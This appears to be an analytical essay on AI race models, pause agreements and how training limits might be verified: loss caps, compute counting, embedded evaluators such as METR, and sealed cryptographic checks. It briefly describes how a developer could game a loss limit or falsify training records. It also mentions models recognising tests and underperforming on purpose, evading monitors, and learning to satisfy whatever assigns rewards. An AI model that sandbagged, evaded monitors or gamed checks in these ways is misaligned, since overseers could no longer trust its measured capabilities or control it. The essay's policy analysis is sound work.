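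2^(T/12) = 1 + 0.293 × 2^(−d/12)

Research capacity in the model doubles every year, so a party that starts cheating a year later needs about half as long to catch up by the same amount. An agreement that also stopped the growth of compute would keep the catch-up time constant, which is a good argument for including chips in any long pause.

In the payoff table, a country that cheats gets 3.2 if nobody notices in time, and 1.0 if the other side notices and starts racing again. A country that complies gets 2.5, so cheating has a lower expected payoff than complying if the chance of timely discovery is at least 32%. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without being nearly certain to catch it, but they have less time to catch it as the pause goes on. Gan estimates that, in the main case, the necessary monitoring costs more after month 19 than either country gains from cooperating. If monitoring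 cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 32, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. Gan chose the values and costs behind these dates for illustration, so only the order of the dates means much.

A foreign rival that keeps racing also undermines the common rule. If American companies cut research to 0.06% of compute while the rival raced, it would overtake them after about 14 months. To keep their lead, they would have to spend at least about 0.9%. The best constant share that keeps them ahead is 2.5%, which lowers the worldwide risk only from 80% to 57%.

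### Models that rivals cannot see

In Gan's racing model each company sets its research share once and keeps it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two companies change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed, and a catastrophe is possible only while the most capable model is ahead of it. A company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises. The outcome depends on the danger λ from racing:

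| Danger from racing | What can last |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | only racing |
| λ between the two limits | racing or pacing, depending on what each expects |
| λ above (1 − g)α | pacing, but not an all-out race |

Pacing here means advancing no faster than safety does, and the factor 1 − g is the speed that companies give up to do this. If both companies pace, each loses growth at rate α but avoids the harm β from its rival's progress, which explains the lower limit. A company that paces while its rival races loses the full α, which explains the upper limit. If α is 2, β is 1 and safety moves at half of top speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both limits because companies then give up less speed by pacing.

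In this model the prisoner's dilemma disappears. Whenever both companies would be better off pacing, pacing can last, because if one speeds up, the other sees it at once and can do the same before the first has time to profit.

The dilemma returns when companies can hide their newest models. If a model stays secret for L months, a company can build a lead of L × (1 − g) months of top-speed progress before its rival notices. At the speed used above, six months of secrecy would give it a three-month lead. For a danger in the middle range, pacing then holds only if L is short enough. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 shows that such delays exist, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators to shorten them.

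*Racing to Ruin*, which the same two economists wrote in July, models companies that can stop but never restart. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at a finite level of capability. If detection is slow enough, they can keep racing until disaster, since neither expects its rival to notice a stop and follow in time. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it also reduces what a company loses by waiting for its rival to stop first. When companies only half trust each other, the temptation to wait can prevent an early stop that would otherwise have worked.

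Disclosure is dangerous in Armstrong's model because it shows a leader that a rival is close, but it also shows a careful company that its rival is being careful. The second effect is probably more important for today's developers, who already know from public tests roughly how close they are but know much less about what their rivals are training.

### What the results depend on

Gan tested many of the assumptions by changing them. The main results keep their direction, but some of the numbers change enormously:

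| Assumption | Original | Changed to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe when racing | 75% | 25% | a common rule lowers the risk by 21 points instead of 69 |
| Duration of the race | 18 months | 36 months | a common rule takes 84 months instead of 69 |
| Prize as a share of the industry's value | 50% | 25% | racing companies spend 8% of compute on research instead of 50% |
| Time for compute to double | 6 months | 3 months | a joint pause can last until month 11 instead of 19 |
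| First country to finish ends the danger from the other | yes | no | a two-year joint pause leaves a risk of 79% instead of 7% |

The last row is the most worrying. The two-year pause looks so effective largely because Gan assumes that whoever finishes first can also make the other country's AI safe, for instance by a defensive intervention. Without that assumption, a slower and less careful follower remains dangerous after the leader has finished.

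The case for slowing down also depends on the assumption that time makes AI safer. In Gan's racing model, a year of safety research removes 64% of the danger at every later level of capability. If safety research achieved nothing, companies in the model would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule, because delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous AI. Outside evaluators could test the assumption by comparing AI models of equal capability built a year apart and counting how often they deceive users or exceed their instructions. Such tests would miss dangers that appear only in stronger models, but if they repeatedly showed no improvement, the case for waiting would be seriously weakened.

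The strength of diffusion is easier to test. If the 81% estimate is right, a follower that lost all access to the leader's know-how would at first advance at less than a fifth of its old speed. No government could cut off access completely. But if American companies blocked most distillation and Chinese models kept improving at almost the same rate, either the true share would be much lower or most of the know-how would be spreading in other ways. Sales figures could also show whether a few months' lead wins customers who stay.

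People may not behave as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

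The researchers had expected people to play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. Instead, players reacted to each other. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development nearly doubled after a rival had done so, and players who fell behind took more risks than those who were ahead. This behavior fits distrust between players better than careful calculation of the danger. But the researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and each player risked only their own setback. A version in which one player's recklessness could ruin both would test the models more closely.

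## Whether limits can be checked without giving secrets away

In several of these models, restraint lasts only if companies notice quickly when a rival speeds up. That requires measurements, but a measurement good enough to expose a cheat also shows rivals how far an honest company has got, and sometimes gives clues about how it got there. OpenAI and Anthropic faced this problem publicly at the end of 2026, when they disagreed about basing a common limit on pretraining loss.

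### OpenAI's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argued that training a language model mostly means training a compressor. A program that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits, and Pachocki thinks surprising new capabilities come mainly from better compression. If so, a falling loss could warn of abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

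*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" once loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. At 0.69, a model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the spring of 2026, had a loss of about 0.88. If loss keeps falling as fast as it has since February, OpenAI will reach 0.70 around the middle of 2027.

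Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross it until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects today's monitors to work less well as models improve, and he expects models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them.

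He admitted that publishing OpenAI's own curve gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. They could also learn something about its strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then dropped sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. So nearly all of OpenAI's progress before late 2025 came from later training stages, and the company has since found a way to improve pretraining again. The curve doesn't show how, but rivals deciding how to allocate their research compute now know that pretraining can still produce gains.

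Anthropic took a similar risk twelve days later, when Kaplan replied with a curve that ends with three models the company had not released, from August, September and November. Within hours, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) pointed them out to Chinese readers and noted that the November model was much more capable than Fable 5.2.

### Anthropic's objections

Kaplan welcomed the data but saw three problems with using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. A developer can change the loss by altering the training set-up or the format of the test. And a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to put more work into reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier stage.

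OpenAI's own models illustrate the first problem. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) report these figures from Kaplan's article:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

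His worry about riskier training is plausible but harder to check. A company barred from improving its base model could train a smaller one much more heavily with rewards, and a model trained that way can learn to satisfy whatever assigns the rewards. Anthropic also pointed out, as Lorica reports, that companies could use the wait to find better training methods. But Pachocki had listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his own proposal, and he wanted other measurements alongside loss, so the two companies disagree less than the headlines suggested.

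### Comparing two companies' losses

Companies can't compare their published curves directly, because each measured loss on its own code, in its own tokens. The tokens matter because loss is an average per token. Suppose one company's software cuts a file of 7,000 bytes into 2,000 tokens and another's cuts it into 2,600. Both models predict the file equally well, so the sum of −ln p over the whole file is 1,800 for each. Their losses still differ:

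1,800 / 2,000 = 0.90

1,800 / 2,600 = 0.69

Under a simple limit per token, a model that splits text into more tokens could fall inside Pachocki's window of transformative capabilities without being any better than a model that splits it into fewer. Davidmanheim raised this objection on the day of the proposal, because Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which would have made Anthropic's models look closer to the limit.

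The remedy is to measure loss per byte:

loss per byte = loss per token × (number of tokens / number of bytes)

This gives 0.257 for both companies. Several OpenAI employees quickly replied that they had not proposed a specific rule and that such an adjustment was easy. OpenAI also changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have distorted its own curve, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures don't correct for this.

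The choice of text is a bigger difficulty. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, notes that the figure also depends on the kind of text in the test. A fair test would need varied text that no company had trained on, so someone independent would have to write or collect it and keep it secret. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could do this fairly easily. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A.

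### Gaming a loss limit

Larsen and his co-authors are more worried about cheating. Their example is a model that can never write the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite, because it gives a probability of zero to text that really occurs. Anyone would notice that. A subtler version might pass. If a developer made its model give a probability of one in a million to tokens that make up 1% of the test text, the average loss would rise by about

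0.01 × (ln 1,000,000 − 0.9) ≈ 0.13

This would hide about ten months of progress at OpenAI's recent pace, and a little further training could remove the block afterwards.

Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the company's training code and data, and by training the model briefly to see whether hidden abilities come back. But the code and data are the secrets that companies most want to protect. Checking that a company hasn't manipulated a single published number takes more access than almost any other kind of inspection, even though the number itself seems to reveal very little. Even with that access, auditors might not agree on what counts as cheating, because a company could have good reasons to change its tokeniser or to train its model to predict several tokens at once.

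A loss limit also leaves companies free to find better methods without using them in a full training run. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang. If the limit goes up or a company breaks the agreement, the company can apply everything it has found at once. Someone might steal the unused methods in the meantime. Most other limits have the same problem, since a company can save up chips or unreleased models.

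Larsen and his colleagues still think that even a simple version would be better than nothing, because it would delay progress for a while and could improve over time. That seems right if companies treat it as a first step. It would be much less useful if companies took credit for limiting pretraining while still reaching automated research through reinforcement learning, which Larsen and his colleagues consider plausible. Someone also has to decide whether a company has crossed the line, and Pachocki did not say who would.

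### What METR could see and say

Another approach is to let a few outsiders see the secrets and publish only their conclusions. The best test of this so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

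Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw: figures on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, scores of internal models, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether a finding depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some of the deletions were hard to describe without revealing what had been deleted.

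Readers can still see METR's main conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the team would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. The estimate from Anthropic's capability index is also still there, so outsiders can dispute the method. But they can't check METR's view that there is no obvious obstacle to further acceleration, because Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

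METR also compared Anthropic's public and private statements, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the confidential version, the company gave a best estimate just under two but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement wasn't false, but "roughly two" would have told readers more. No outsider could have known this without access to the private report.

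Sam McCandlish of Anthropic conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the redacted material was commercially sensitive. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". A second evaluator with the same access would help, because readers could see whether two independent teams reached the same conclusion. Mowshowitz would have Congress subpoena the full report. That would give elected officials the evidence, but also expose Anthropic's secrets to many more people.

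Some of what companies hide may not be very damaging to reveal. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspected that the unredacted version of METR's early November report contained Anthropic's loss figures. Anthropic published its loss curve in early December, after OpenAI had published its own. If Calvin was right, Anthropic released information that had been considered too sensitive for readers a month earlier. The information would have been about as useful to rivals on both dates, so Anthropic probably released it because OpenAI had already disclosed its own.

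### Other ways to check

Kaplan wants to replace a single limit on loss with three measures: an overall capability score, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would confirm the figures. Others would rather count chips, or build equipment that checks a claim without revealing the model.

| Method | What rivals would learn | What it misses | Between countries |
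|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on a shared text | how good a company's base models are | reinforcement learning, gaming | needs access to unreleased models |
| Counting compute | number of chips, size of training runs | better methods | the most practical, since chips and power use are hard to hide |
| Capability tests | how good unreleased models are | skills nobody tests, models that hold back | easy for published models only |
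| AI's share of research | where AI helps most with research | has no agreed unit | unlikely, as it relies on records and interviews |
| Embedded evaluators | little, if they keep confidences | whatever the company withholds | each side would have to admit the other's people |
| Sealed or cryptographic checks | little more than yes or no | undeclared training runs | promising, but not ready |

**Counting compute** reveals the least about methods, but an inspector who relied on it alone would have missed the acceleration at Anthropic. The pace of progress there roughly doubled, and METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. For this reason, a METR employee called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute".

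Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, still prefers compute caps to a limit on models' loss, because companies under a loss limit would keep accumulating better methods. A cap on research compute would also slow the search for new methods, since it limits experiments. But research is hard to tell apart from other uses of compute. The same chips can serve customers in the morning and run experiments in the afternoon, and a power meter can't show the difference, so an inspector would need to see what the chips are running.

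**Capability tests** measure what people worry about, and anyone can run them on published models. The US government's CAISI has tested Chinese open-weight models without China's permission. Testing unreleased models requires the developer's cooperation, and the scores would show rivals how large its private lead is. The tests are also getting less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A model that recognises a test might also perform worse on purpose, or its developer might train it to.

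**The share of research done by AI** would be the most direct warning that progress is about to speed up, but the available measures differ widely. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast. Part of the gap may be due to waiting for chips, since a researcher can finish an experiment's code in an hour and then wait days to run it. Anthropic's employees also disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

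The Washington think tank IFP proposes shifting staff and compute into safety work or applications when specific kinds of automated research reach certain thresholds, which it leaves to later analysis. The thresholds would be hard to set because even the basic trend is in dispute. By August, Anthropic's tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up.

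Embedded evaluators are well suited to checking rules that don't depend on such estimates, like Amodei's proposal that companies wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one. An evaluator would need to know when the model finished training and who used it for what, and most of that would be in access logs. METR has already found it very useful to know when a model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. Publishing that a company waited 90 days would reveal almost nothing to rivals about how it trained the model.

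**Sealed or cryptographic checks** would reduce the need to trust an evaluator to keep secrets. To check a limit on loss, a company could load its model into a sealed computer, and a third party could load the secret test text. The computer would report only whether the loss was above or below the limit. Neither party would see what the other had loaded, and rivals wouldn't learn the exact loss.

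A similar idea could verify a training run. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, who now works at OpenAI, suggested that chips regularly record a fingerprint of the model's weights during training. A fingerprint is a short string of characters, calculated from the weights, that would come out differently if anyone changed them. The developer later hands over a description of the run, and inspectors pick segments at random and repeat them, to see whether the described data and settings really lead from one fingerprint to the next. If the developer falsified 5% of the segments and inspectors repeated 60, they would find at least one with a probability of

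1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

In a run of 10,000 segments, the repetition would take only 0.6% of the original compute. It could also happen inside a sealed computer, so that inspectors never see the data. Chips don't always round numbers in the same order, so inspectors would have to tolerate small differences, and a cheat could try to exploit that tolerance. The method shows only that a declared run was reported honestly. It can't detect a second run in an undeclared data centre, so inspectors would also have to count chips.

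Most of this verification technology exists only as research. IFP recommends that CAISI and industry set up a consortium to build prototypes, test hardware and eventually a "fully verifiable data center". It also recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor other countries' compute without their consent. This is a sensible hedge because the agencies can start work before anyone signs an agreement.

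### Secrecy or mistrust

Among American companies, secrecy looks like the smaller problem. OpenAI and Anthropic published sensitive curves within two weeks of each other, though no law required it, and Anthropic showed METR far more than METR had expected. The companies guard their training methods much more carefully than their models' performance, and outsiders need to know only the performance to check most limits. Checking for a gamed loss is an exception, but evaluators bound to confidentiality could do it.

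Even in this friendly exchange, mistrust caused more trouble than the tokeniser objection itself, which had a simple technical answer. Davidmanheim complained that someone making an offer in good faith shouldn't leave the other side to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair. If an independent body had set the units, the argument might never have started.

Mistrust is clearly the greater obstacle between the United States and China. Nuclear inspectors have faced a version of this problem. In the late 1990s, American and Russian engineers worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency on equipment that could examine a closed container and show only a green or red light to indicate whether it held weapons plutonium. This kept the weapon's design secret, but the country being inspected still had to trust that the equipment wasn't secretly recording anything, and the inspectors had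 to trust that nobody had rigged the green light. The governments never used the system.

A sealed computer for AI models would raise the same doubts, and Chinese officials would have particular reason to worry if it contained American chips. Each country would also want to know that the other had no undeclared data centres, and a sealed computer can't prove that. But an agreement doesn't need perfect detection. In Gan's example, a one-in-three chance of catching a cheat in time was enough, and counting chips might provide that chance while the better methods are being developed. American and Chinese engineers could build a test data centre together and spend a year trying to cheat it before either government had to rely on the design.
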